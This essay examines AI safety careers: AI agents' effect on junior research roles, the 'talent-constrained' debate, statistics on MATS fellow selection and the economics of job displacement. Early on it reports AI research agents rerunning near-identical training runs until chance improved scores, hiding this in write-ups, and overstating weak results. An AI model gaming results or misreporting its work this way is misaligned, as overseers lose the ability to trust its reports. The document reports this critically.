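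In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, its research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent effort for each working day of their own. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. They also had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

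Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. A lab might once have given a new hire much the same tasks to learn on.

Agents did much worse on judgement in the tests published in 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but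 both of their papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of two and one out of six.

The agents' ideas were often close to those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that a machine had written the work. Still, a supervisor would recognise most of these mistakes from beginners' work.

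*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. Two models had to invent a method of training language models that matched a recent human one, which neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups hid this or barely mentioned it, so people had to check every result.

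Agents therefore need supervision from the same people who supervise juniors. A senior researcher who spends an afternoon finding out that an agent's result was noise has less time for a junior. If agents produce more per hour of checking than juniors do, an organisation that cares only about this year's output will take on fewer juniors, even though its supervisors are as busy as ever.

Agents could also increase the number of places for juniors. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them, apparently because people now ask their agents. If agents answer a junior's routine technical questions, a supervisor might direct four juniors instead of three, which would raise the number of places in the invented example from 300 to 400. Employers may not want to fill those places, however, and would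 probably prefer juniors who can check an agent's work to those whose main skill is writing the code themselves.

AI may not lack judgement for long, either. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. They also tested GPT-6 Astra, which did better, though mostly by drawing on its memory of the human method. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, including planning research projects. AI had failed every task when an Epoch researcher tried something similar in February. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The evidence supports the interviewees' view that execution loses value first, but it gives much less support to the idea that developing good research taste will protect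 a newcomer from competition for a whole career.

### Whether juniors have time to become senior

A person who finishes a fellowship in spring 2027, finds a job at once and spends three years as a junior would start supervising others in 2030. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The MATS interviewees' forecast of two to five years, counted from late 2025, ends between late 2027 and late 2030. If either forecast is right, much of the work a junior learns on could disappear before the training is over.

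As a rough illustration with invented probabilities, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes over most safety research in 2028, a 30% chance that it does so in 2031 and a 30% chance in 2036. A junior who becomes a supervisor in 2030 would then have zero, one or six years in that role before the change, a weighted average of 2.1. Someone ready to supervise in 2027 would have one, four or nine years, an average of 4.3. On these numbers, an organisation that can recruit an experienced person now gets about twice as many years of senior work from them as from a junior it has to train first.

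The case for training juniors is weakest if one expects AI to take over soon and hires them mainly to have more senior people later. Even on short timelines, a junior who does useful work in the first year is worth hiring. So a newcomer who expects rapid progress has a reason to prefer a job with early results to one that mostly offers good training.

Two of the assumptions may be too pessimistic. People might still be needed to direct and check AI researchers after 2028, and OpenAI describes its planned system as working under human supervision. If so, research judgement could be most valuable just after the calculation's cutoff. The three-year estimate could also be wrong. Juniors with agents might learn faster, because they can run many more experiments and see sooner which ideas fail, or more slowly, because they no longer struggle with the details themselves. Nobody seems to have good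 data on this yet.

### The dispute over "talent-constrained"

Many applicants feel misled by a field that keeps asking for more people. The complaint is several years old. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023) found 28 entry-level research and software jobs in AI safety in the United States on the 80,000 Hours board in May 2023. American universities produce more than 65,000 computer science graduates a year. If 1% of them wanted such a job, there would be 23 people for each opening.

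This exaggerates the imbalance, because it compares one day's job listings with a whole year's graduates. If a listing stayed up for a month on average, the board would have carried about 336 such jobs over the year, or one for every two of the interested graduates. The comparison also ignores jobs that were never on the board, and graduates who weren't good enough. On the other hand, some listings weren't jobs. Six of the board's 72 technical listings, which covered all levels of experience, only invited people to express an interest, and nine of the 40 operations listings were general applications for no particular post.

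*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* argues that the supply of applicants across effective altruism has far outrun demand, and that the movement will damage its reputation if it oversells its need for people. The post mentions a woman who had spent eight years at a leading organisation and was struggling to find another job, in competition with newcomers. One case from the wider movement isn't strong evidence about AI safety, but it suggests that someone can have years of experience without being the kind of senior person employers are short of.

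The argument returned in February 2026, in a forum discussion titled *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. A job seeker called Nicolae asked why organisations with money and excellent applicants don't create more jobs if their problems are so urgent. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with great credentials often don't fit the roles, which tend to require a particular skillset and a lot of knowledge of the field. He added that a problem can need more people even if the organisations working on it don't have enough managers to take them on.

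Nicolae objected that any employer with 300 good applicants will choose the one who can start producing soonest, so selectivity shows only that there are plenty of people to choose from. Technology companies hired quickly and trained people on the job when demand jumped during the pandemic, and Nicolae argued that a field that believed it had five to ten years would do the same. If the field is short of management, Nicolae added, donors should pay for more managers and training. Another participant compared the call for more people to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over town and runs out after the first 50 customers.

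The pandemic comparison is weaker than it looks, since many of those companies laid off large numbers of people in 2022 and 2023, and a research group of ten can't recover from a bad round of hiring as easily. The point about selectivity is good, because a crowded market and a shortage of supervisors would both make employers demanding. But if employers were picky only because they had many applicants to choose from, they would fill their posts quickly with excellent people. Posts that stay empty and fellowships that run below capacity suggest that something else is wrong. However, the evidence for empty posts is mostly anecdotal, and the fellowship evidence doesn't show how many places go unused.

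Barnes also concedes much of the complaint in the second reason. If organisations can't absorb more people, a general appeal for more people mostly lengthens the queue, even if the cause needs them. An appeal for research managers, security specialists or people with government experience would be more accurate, and fewer juniors would take it as a promise of a job. The suggestion that donors pay for managers and training is also sound, and close to Zurek's conclusion that new training programmes would do most good if they aimed at more senior people or the remaining gaps. Money alone can't quickly increase the number of people organisations can absorb, though, because experienced managers who also understand the research are among the people in shortest supply.

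A newcomer can partly avoid the bottleneck by training somewhere with supervisors to spare, such as a doctoral programme or a large software company, and applying to safety organisations later. This takes no time from the field's senior people and gives the newcomer good job prospects outside the field. But a doctorate takes at least four years, and anybody who started one in 2027 would finish after every date in the interviewees' forecast.

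## How well selection separates the admitted from the rejected

When a fellowship has more than 2,000 applicants for 120 places, the difference any one entrant makes depends partly on how well the fellowship selects. If selectors could measure promise exactly, the last person admitted would be a little better than the first person rejected. If they can't tell the two apart, chance decides who gets the place, and the fellowship can expect to do about as well with either.

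The two people may still turn out very differently. One could found a research organisation while the other gives up research within a year. But if nobody can tell in advance which is which, the person who barely got in has no good reason to expect to do better than the person who narrowly missed out. Poor selection also means that a programme rejects some people who would have done better than many of its fellows.

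### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed evidence is about MATS. MATS (2026) is a set of 31 short analyses of five cohorts of applicants, dated 10 May 2026 and hosted outside MATS's own domain. One of the methods notes refers to an instruction file for Anthropic's Claude, so an AI model probably did part of the work. In several places the text disagrees with the tables. On its own website, MATS describes much the same three stages for its winter 2027 round and tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, which fits the summer 2026 figure. The statistical findings don't seem to appear there.

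In summer 2026, a language model first screened applicants on what they had written about their background and motivation, then graded the materials of those who remained. For the empirical track, a formula combined the grades into a single score, weighting research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. It multiplied the research grade by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' topics. People who passed this stage applied to particular mentors, who often set work tests or held interviews and then ranked the applicants they wanted.

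| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

Mentors had also ranked all 63 people on the waiting list. The number of places limited the offers but not the rankings, so MATS could probably have filled 50% more places with people a mentor was willing to take. The middle rows of the table are less certain than they look, because MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* counts 1,059 people who applied to particular mentors, while the table has 804.

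### Whether the score and the mentors agreed

The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who succeeded had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

In the empirical track, the central score predicted whether at least one mentor would rank an applicant. Its AUC was 0.82 among all applicants, but only 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The first figure is partly circular, because most low-scoring applicants never reached a mentor who could rank them.

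Even the second figure has some odd results behind it. In MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked 38% of the people in the top tenth by score, 30% of those in the third tenth from the bottom, and only 2% of those in the fourth from the bottom. The text describes a "strong floor" below which almost nobody gets ranked, and suggests cutting off the lowest 30–40% of this group. By the table's figures, a 40% cutoff would have removed 33 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked. Some of these low scorers probably came in by a side route, because a language model recommended them for a particular mentor, in which case it's good that the route existed.

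Individual mentors' preferences also varied. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the score with rankings by 25 mentors or teams and finds correlations from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Most of the mentors or teams ranked ten people or fewer, so much of the spread in correlations could be chance.

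MATS's main pool included 23 trainees of Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had assessed them separately in a parallel selection process. Of these, 14 failed on the central score and nine passed. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that eight of the 14 still got a ranking, possibly from Nanda. That is almost the same proportion as the five of nine among those who passed, so the score did not help predict the final decision for these 23 people.

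The same analysis counts another exception as a clear success. MATS advanced 14 applicants with excellent coding scores whom it would otherwise have rejected at the second stage. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest regular candidates. However, those regular candidates had an average central score close to zero, while the coders' average was slightly above that of everyone who reached the mentors. A fairer comparison would be with that whole group, of whom mentors ranked 19%. The coders' rate was higher, at 36%, but with only 14 people the difference could be luck.

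### What applications predict about performance

Selectors can agree and still pick the wrong people, so checking their choices requires knowing how well the fellows did afterwards. MATS's tenth cohort, in summer 2026, had no ratings yet in May 2026, so the evidence comes from cohorts 7, 8 and 9, which MATS chose by other methods. Mentors rated the fellows in those cohorts on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

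All three cohorts took the same coding test. Reviewers could see the scores, so as expected, the scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But in MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, their correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, in samples of 57, 70 and 71 fellows. The pooled correlation is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so a strong positive link between coding scores and ratings among fellows is very unlikely.

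Coding ability may still be useful. Someone admitted with a poor coding score must usually have had another strength, such as good research or an unusual commitment to safety, while someone with an excellent score could get in with less of these. Among the people admitted, weaker coders will then tend to be stronger in other ways, which can cancel out a real advantage from coding. Consistent with this, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). MATS's analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. The winter 2027 round still has a coding assessment of three to five hours for some empirical applicants, although it may be a different test.

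MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows can be explained by all the application-stage measures combined. A figure of 100% would mean that these measures predict every fellow's rating exactly, and 0% would mean that they do no better than guessing the average for everyone.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | After adjusting for the number of predictors |
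|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | about 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 12% |

The summary of the 31 analyses gives the share as "at most ~25%", but two of the three cohorts are above that. The unadjusted figures are probably too high, though, because a model with many predictors will fit some of the random variation in such small samples. Nine random predictors would explain about 17% of the variation among 55 fellows on average. The last column makes the standard adjustment for this, assuming the models used every feature listed (five for cohort 7 and nine for the others). MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives smaller samples for the first two cohorts, 37 and 58, which would lower the adjusted figures a little further.

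Human judgement seems to have contributed most of the predictive power. Reviewers graded applicants on research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* finds that these four grades alone explained 16% of the variation in ratings in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. The same adjustment lowers both to about 12%, a correlation of 0.35. A language model's counts of each applicant's skills explained only 5% and 6%, or about 1% after adjustment. However, these counts are a crude version of the method MATS used in 2026, and the full version might do better.

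If MATS had become much better at choosing fellows, we might expect their ratings to rise. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, by MATS, gives an average rating of 7.20 out of 10 for cohort 6, then 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the next three. It calls this stable, which is roughly right, but it also says that the share of fellows rated 8 or above stayed around 25–35%, when it ranged from 22% to 40%. Cohort 9 did best on both measures and was the first with some central review, but one good cohort isn't much evidence for the new method. Average ratings fell in cohort 8, contrary to the claim by people at MATS that they have risen with every cohort.

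The ratings are an imperfect measure of how good a fellow is. Mentors tend to give a fellow similar marks on all four dimensions, so one general impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation. Reviewers also graded each fellow's research plan, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between those grades and the mentors' ratings. An application can't predict the random part of a rating, so its correlation with the fellow's real quality is probably higher than 0.35. If two mentors' independent ratings of the same fellow had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), the application's correlation with real quality would be about 0.45.

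One outside test of MATS's score doesn't rely on mentors' opinions. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a project for the 2026 cohort and gave applicants a five-hour research engineering task, designed independently of the score. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of 0.05 between the score and task results among the 87 people who completed the task, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. This is disappointing, but all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which may have lowered the correlation.

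### The missing ratings of rejected applicants

Nobody rates the people who didn't get in, and this makes selection look less accurate than it is. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height is a great advantage in basketball, but the correlation between height and success is much weaker among professionals than it would be if everyone played.

If *r* is the correlation among the people admitted, and *u* is how many times more widely scores vary in the full pool, the standard correction is:

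**Correlation in the full pool = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).**

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the standard deviation of scores is twice as large among all applicants as among fellows. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the bottom is √(1 − 0.25 + 1), or about 1.32, so the corrected correlation is about 0.76. A score that explains 25% of the variation among fellows would therefore explain about 57% among all applicants.

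The formula assumes that, across the whole pool, each extra point on the score predicts the same improvement and the unexplained variation is the same size. Because scores range much more widely in the full pool, they explain a larger share of the variation there. The formula also assumes that the programme selected on this score alone. MATS used several scores, and its mentors added their own tests and interviews, so the correction is only a rough guide.

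Correcting for range restriction raises the human reviewers' correlation from 0.35 to 0.60 if grades vary twice as much in the full pool as among those admitted, and to 0.49 if they vary one and a half times as much. The analyses don't report how much these grades varied in the full pool.

Research on hiring in general suggests being careful with large corrections. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier reviews had often corrected too much. Many of the underlying studies tested employees who had been hired without the test, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' would have. After revising the estimates, they concluded that hiring methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets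 the same planned questions, predicted performance best, with a correlation of about 0.42. Some other researchers think the revision removed too much of the correction.

MATS selected partly on these grades, so some correction is right in its case. But 0.60 would mean that reading an application predicts performance much better than the best ordinary hiring method, which is hard to believe. A figure of 0.4 to 0.5 seems more plausible for the full pool.

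### Two candidates near the cutoff

A high score is usually partly due to ability and partly due to luck, and the luck won't carry over to the job. The best forecast of a candidate's performance is therefore closer to the average than their score is. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a group varies), the forecast is the score multiplied by *r*. The same goes for the gap between two candidates:

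**Expected true gap = *r* × observed gap.**

With a correlation of 0.5 between scores and performance, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above another should perform half a standard deviation better on average. The table also gives the chance that the higher scorer performs better, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Observed gap | Expected true gap | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
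|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 66% |
| 2 | 1 | 79% |

The gap at the cutoff is far smaller than any of these. If MATS had ranked all 2,203 applicants together by a score of this kind, the 126th and 127th would typically have been about 0.004 standard deviations apart. The expected true gap between them would be 0.002, and the admitted applicant would be the better of the two barely more than half the time.

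Correcting for range restriction doesn't change the forecast difference in performance between two applicants. In the earlier example, the correlation rose from 0.5 among fellows to 0.76 in the full pool. But the full pool is more varied, so a gap of one standard deviation among fellows is only half a standard deviation there, and the forecast difference is the same. A selection process can therefore be very good at separating strong applicants from hopeless ones and still be almost no use for choosing between applicants with similar scores.

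Larger groups are easier to tell apart. On the same assumptions, the 126 people with offers would score about 0.54 standard deviations above the next 63 on average, and should perform 0.27 standard deviations better. But only about 32 of the 126 applicants who would have performed best would get offers. Most of the others with offers would still be well above the average applicant.

These figures measure performance in standard deviations, but the value of the work may not follow a bell curve. If a few researchers produce work worth many times as much as everyone else's, a small difference in expected performance between the chosen candidate and the next could matter more than it appears to. The two would still be just as hard to tell apart in advance.

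### Running the same round again

A hiring round repeated with the same applicants might produce a different winner if the interview questions, work test and reviewers' moods changed. If five such repeats would produce three or four different winners, the employer has little reason to think that the actual winner was far ahead of the runner-up.

Even very reliable tests can fail to separate people with similar scores. The SAT, the American university entrance exam, has had decades of development and has many questions. Around 2010, scores from two attempts at a section would have had a correlation of at least 0.9. Yet the standard error of the difference between two students' scores was 40 to 45 points on a scale from 200 to 800, so a gap of 40 points could easily be chance. Employers ask fewer questions and mark the answers more subjectively, though they can also look at past work and speak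 to people who know the candidate.

If MATS ran its summer 2026 selection twice and applicants' scores in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.9, about 81 of the 126 people offered places in the first round would get offers again in the second, and the other 45 would lose their places. At a correlation of 0.6, only about 41 would get offers both times. The strongest applicants would nearly always get offers, while anyone close to the cutoff would have roughly an even chance.

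No programme repeats a whole round like this, but some applicants go through something similar. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports interviews with twelve mentors in a single round, five of whom said yes. yeedrag got into ERA and Astra but not MATS. Mentors and programmes look for different things, so not all of this disagreement is error, but each applicant's result still depended on who happened to be judging.

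*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 post by the researcher Lawrence Chan, describes where the errors come from. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI were expected to spend only about ten minutes on each application. A candidate may get a coding problem much like one they solved last week, or be interviewed at a time of day when they think poorly. Chan also knew of a very good candidate whom an employer rejected because of a clerical error and later hired for the same job.

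For the post, an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people already motivated by AI safety and compared how promising each had seemed at a first meeting with how promising they seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, so the first impressions were neither too kind nor too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher recalled the first impressions after learning how people turned out, which probably made the remembered impressions too accurate.

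Watching people work for longer should help, and it is one reason employers trust fellowships. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, says in the same post that even extended work trials left a lot of uncertainty. Performance seemed to depend heavily on things like whether people came into the office and how much attention Barnes gave them. Employers usually want to know how fast someone will improve, which is harder to judge than what they can do now. An AI lab once discussed firing Barnes. But stories like this come from people who succeeded after a rejection, so we can't tell from them how many rejections were correct.

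A fellowship could measure its own accuracy near the cutoff. It could admit 20 of the 40 applicants closest to the cutoff by lottery, then check whether those it had scored higher later got better ratings. Following up the people it rejected would be less informative about selection, because the fellowship itself may have improved the people it took. A lottery would need the consent of mentors, who give their time for free and want to choose whom they work with. It would also take several cohorts to get a clear answer, because with 20 people even a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

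## Whether one more entrant adds a job or takes one

If two applicants near the cutoff are about equally good and the number of places is fixed, the one who gets in takes the place from the other. But employers and funders may create more posts when they see more good people, and then an entrant displaces somebody only some of the time. Between 2013 and 2015, writers on career choice argued about how often this displacement happens, and most ended up estimating an entrant's effect in fractions of a job.

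### The debate of 2013 to 2015

In January 2013 Paul Christiano, later a well-known alignment researcher, described a series of increasingly careful ways to judge the effect of taking a job. The first few resemble MacAskill's simple and simplistic views, but add that an altruist can give away a salary that a substitute would spend differently.

Christiano then argued that one more person willing to do a job lowers its pay very slightly, which leads employers to hire slightly more people. How much the total amount of that work rises depends on how strongly employers and other workers react to pay. Christiano thought that in most industries workers move readily to better-paid jobs elsewhere, so other people leaving offsets nearly all of the increase and the total hardly changes. Christiano finally considered the whole economy, where a person who chooses work for altruistic reasons slightly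 changes what the workforce is willing to do for a given wage. Christiano offered all this tentatively and hoped that people who knew more economics would improve on it.

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn attacked the popular argument that work in a harmful industry is excusable because someone else would do it anyway. Kuhn pointed out that some firms hire everyone who is good enough, so a new employee takes nobody's place. Even in an ordinary market, an extra worker leads to some extra employment. Kuhn also argued that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out in general what would have happened otherwise.

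Christiano agreed in the comments that altruists who invoked replaceability often made their analysis worse. But he argued that being unable to see how a firm makes its decisions is no reason to assume that one more person taking a job means one more person doing that work. He said the ordinary economic answer is still the best starting point in such cases. Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that a person's net direct impact in a harmful career is zero, and guessed that one more worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job in a normal market.

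In 2015, however, Todd admitted that 80,000 Hours had, in its early days, occasionally presented direct impact as typically near zero and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Todd apologised, mainly because the simple argument may have put people off working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. The new advice was to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, or to concentrate on things that are easier to judge, such as whether the job suits you. This backed away from an estimate that had been stated too confidently, but didn't supply a better one. The closest thing to a better estimate had come out a year earlier, in an economic analysis that Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan wrote for 80,000 Hours.

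### The elasticity formula

Elasticity is the percentage change in labour supplied or demanded for a one per cent change in pay. Here e_d is the size of the demand elasticity, which describes employers, and e_s is the supply elasticity, which describes workers.

Take a market that employs *N* people, and let one more person arrive who will work at the going wage. Pay falls by *x* per cent, until the market has room for the newcomer. Employers create *N* × e_d × *x*/100 new jobs, and *N* × e_s × *x*/100 of the existing workers leave for something better. Together these two changes have to make room for exactly one person, so they add up to one. Only the employers' part raises total employment, and its share of the sum is:

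**Jobs added by one entrant = e_d ÷ (e_s + e_d).**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people work in a field, the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 1.5. A 1% fall in pay would create five jobs and drive out 15 workers, making room for 20 newcomers. Making room for one newcomer would take a twentieth of that fall, or 0.05%, which would create a quarter of a job and drive out three-quarters of a worker.

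If the two elasticities are equal, each entrant adds half a job. If the number of places is fixed, e_d is zero and the entrant adds nothing. If employers will take any number of people at the going wage, e_d is infinite, pay doesn't need to fall, and the entrant adds a whole job. The fraction of a job an entrant adds is one minus *p* in the net contribution formula, so if an entrant adds a quarter of a job, there is a 75% chance that someone else would otherwise have filled the post.

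O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepts that no employer cuts pay by 0.05% because one more person applied, but argues that employers put off adjusting until enough small changes have built up. If 1,000 extra workers would lead firms to create 250 jobs, each worker adds a quarter of a job on average, although most individually change nothing. A fellowship might work the same way. If it opened ten more places whenever the number of strong applicants rose by 50, each strong applicant would have a one in 50 chance of triggering the expansion and would add 0.2 of a place on average.

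### Estimates for different occupations

The analysis for 80,000 Hours concludes that no single figure fits every occupation, and gives rough ranges:

| Type of work | Example | Jobs added per entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Rules limit the number of places | British medical schools, barristers' training | About 0 |
| Pay can't fall to match supply and demand | Garment factories with a binding minimum wage | About 0 |
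| Workers can easily move to other industries | Banking, consultancy | Under 0.5 |
| Both sides react weakly to pay | Qualified doctors in Britain | About 0.5 |
| Workers strongly prefer this field | Charities | 0.5 to 1 |
| Employers can't find enough suitable people | GiveWell, a charity evaluator | Close to 1 |

These are informed guesses, because economists rarely have the data to measure both elasticities in a single occupation. One study that O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites put the elasticity of nurses' supply to an individual hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. If the elasticity of demand were one, an extra nurse would add 0.2 to 0.4 of a job at the hospital by the first study's estimate and 0.9 by the second's.

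AI safety looks most like the charity row, since many people in it would stay even if the pay got worse. But the charity figure is high because newcomers push pay down, committed workers stay anyway, and charities spend the savings on more staff. A fellowship that gets twice as many applicants doesn't usually cut its stipend. When pay stays fixed and applicants outnumber jobs, the situation is closer to that of the garment workers, and each newcomer adds one person to the queue. Strong commitment to the field can therefore lead to more jobs if pay falls, but otherwise to a longer queue.

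O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also argues that a person's effect can change over a career. Someone who enters a British medical school takes one of a limited number of places, but a qualified doctor who stays in medicine adds perhaps half a doctor. Posts that stay empty because no suitable person can be found should be rare at entry level and more common among specialists. That fits the evidence on AI safety, where juniors compete for supervised places and employers struggle to find research managers. However, the analysis assumes that all workers in a market are about equally skilled, so it can't show whether the entrant does the job better than the person who would otherwise have had it.

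### Slots, bars and rising bars

Where pay hardly changes, how an organisation decides the number of people it hires matters more than its response to wages. In slot hiring, it fixes the number of positions, offers them to the best candidates and goes down the list if anyone declines. In bar hiring, it sets a standard and hires everyone who meets it.

Hiring for a fixed number of slots makes sense when the first hire is worth much more than the next, as with someone to run the payroll. It is also easier to oversee, because a director can check that a manager filled three posts but can't easily check the manager's opinion that seven candidates were good enough. Hiring everyone who clears a bar suits work such as research, where a tenth project may be nearly as useful as the ninth.

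Someone who wins one of a fixed number of slots displaces the runner-up, but when an employer hires everyone who clears a bar, a new hire appears to displace nobody. Kuhn's example of bar hiring was Jane Street, a trading firm that was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Kuhn thought bar hiring might be especially common in software and finance, but admitted that the evidence was anecdotal.

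Christiano replied by asking how the hiring bar got so high. A firm that hires anyone who brings in more than they cost will seem, to people inside it, willing to hire any number of talented people. But as more good people enter the industry, they use up the best opportunities, so the next hire is worth less and the firm gradually raises the bar. This shuts out people who would have just cleared the old bar. They may apply to a different firm two years later, and nobody will connect their rejection with the earlier entrant.

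Suppose 50 strong researchers join a field in which every organisation hires anyone who meets its standard, and all 50 get jobs. Managers then have less time for each person, so they raise their standards a little and, over the next two years, turn away 30 people they would once have hired. The 50 entrants have added a net 20 jobs, or 0.4 each, even though every manager could truthfully say they never rejected anyone because the posts were full.

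Christiano's argument shows that one more entrant probably adds less than one job, but not how much less. If a field has far more good projects than people to do them, the hiring bar may hardly move for years. It will rise quickly if each extra person uses up something scarce, such as a supervisor's time.

Many fellowships have both a maximum size and a minimum standard. If a programme has room for 30 fellows and 26 applicants meet the standard, one more good applicant adds a fellow, but if 45 meet it, one more doesn't change the number admitted. An applicant who can't tell which situation applies might estimate a 25% chance that there is room to spare, and so expect to add a quarter of a fellow on average. An applicant below the standard neither adds a fellow nor displaces one, but takes up some of the reviewers' time.

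### Fellowships, nonprofits, labs and independent work

The closest equivalent in AI safety to a British medical school is a fellowship whose mentors already have enough good candidates. In summer 2026, MATS had a waiting list of people its mentors wanted, so one more strong applicant that season would almost certainly have taken someone else's place. This does not apply to fellowships that run below capacity.

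The number of mentors isn't fixed either. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS reports that it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. So MATS could have accepted more mentors if it had been willing to lower its standards and had the money to pay for more fellows. Having many good applicants could persuade it to accept more mentors, but only in a later round.

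A nonprofit that spends a fixed grant entirely on staff has a demand elasticity of one. With $2 million a year, it can employ 20 people who cost $100,000 each, or 21 if the cost per person falls by 5%. Under the formula, an entrant would then add 0.67 of a job if the supply elasticity were 0.5, and 0.25 if it were three. But this requires the nonprofit to cut pay, and most would rather keep their salary scale and hire better people. In that case the entrant adds no jobs until the next grant. The nonprofit might get a larger grant by telling its funder about an excellent candidate it can't afford, and the funder would then decide whether to pay for another job.

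Safety teams at labs have more money than nonprofits but often have a headcount, the number of posts the company has approved for the year. If a team has six posts and seven outstanding candidates, it hires six. A determined manager can sometimes get a seventh post approved by promising to hire one fewer person next year, but this adds a researcher for only a year. Over several years, a rich company may add more posts in response to good applicants than a nonprofit can, since it can afford to enlarge a team that keeps finding them.

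A self-directed researcher needs no employer, so one who lives on savings and works alone adds one person to the field and displaces nobody. One who lives on a grant may displace another applicant if the funder gives out a fixed sum each year, but not if the funder has more money than good proposals. Either way, the application takes up some of the grantmakers' scarce time. Independent researchers also usually lack the supervision that juniors need, so each may add much less than a full researcher's output.

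### Whether funders add places when applicants are plentiful

In most of these cases, whether one more entrant adds a job in the long run depends on funders. The clearest sign that funders and programmes respond to good applicants is that ERA decided in 2023 to take more fellows than it had planned. SPAR's expansion after a surge of interest and a large grant to Kairos is further evidence.

The number of jobs has grown much more slowly than the number of applicants. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that fellow applications are growing 1.8-fold a year and mentor applications 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be almost six times as many fellow applications but only about twice as many researchers. These figures are rough, and another version of the post gives a growth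 rate of 1.5-fold for mentor applications and a higher rate for fellow applications.

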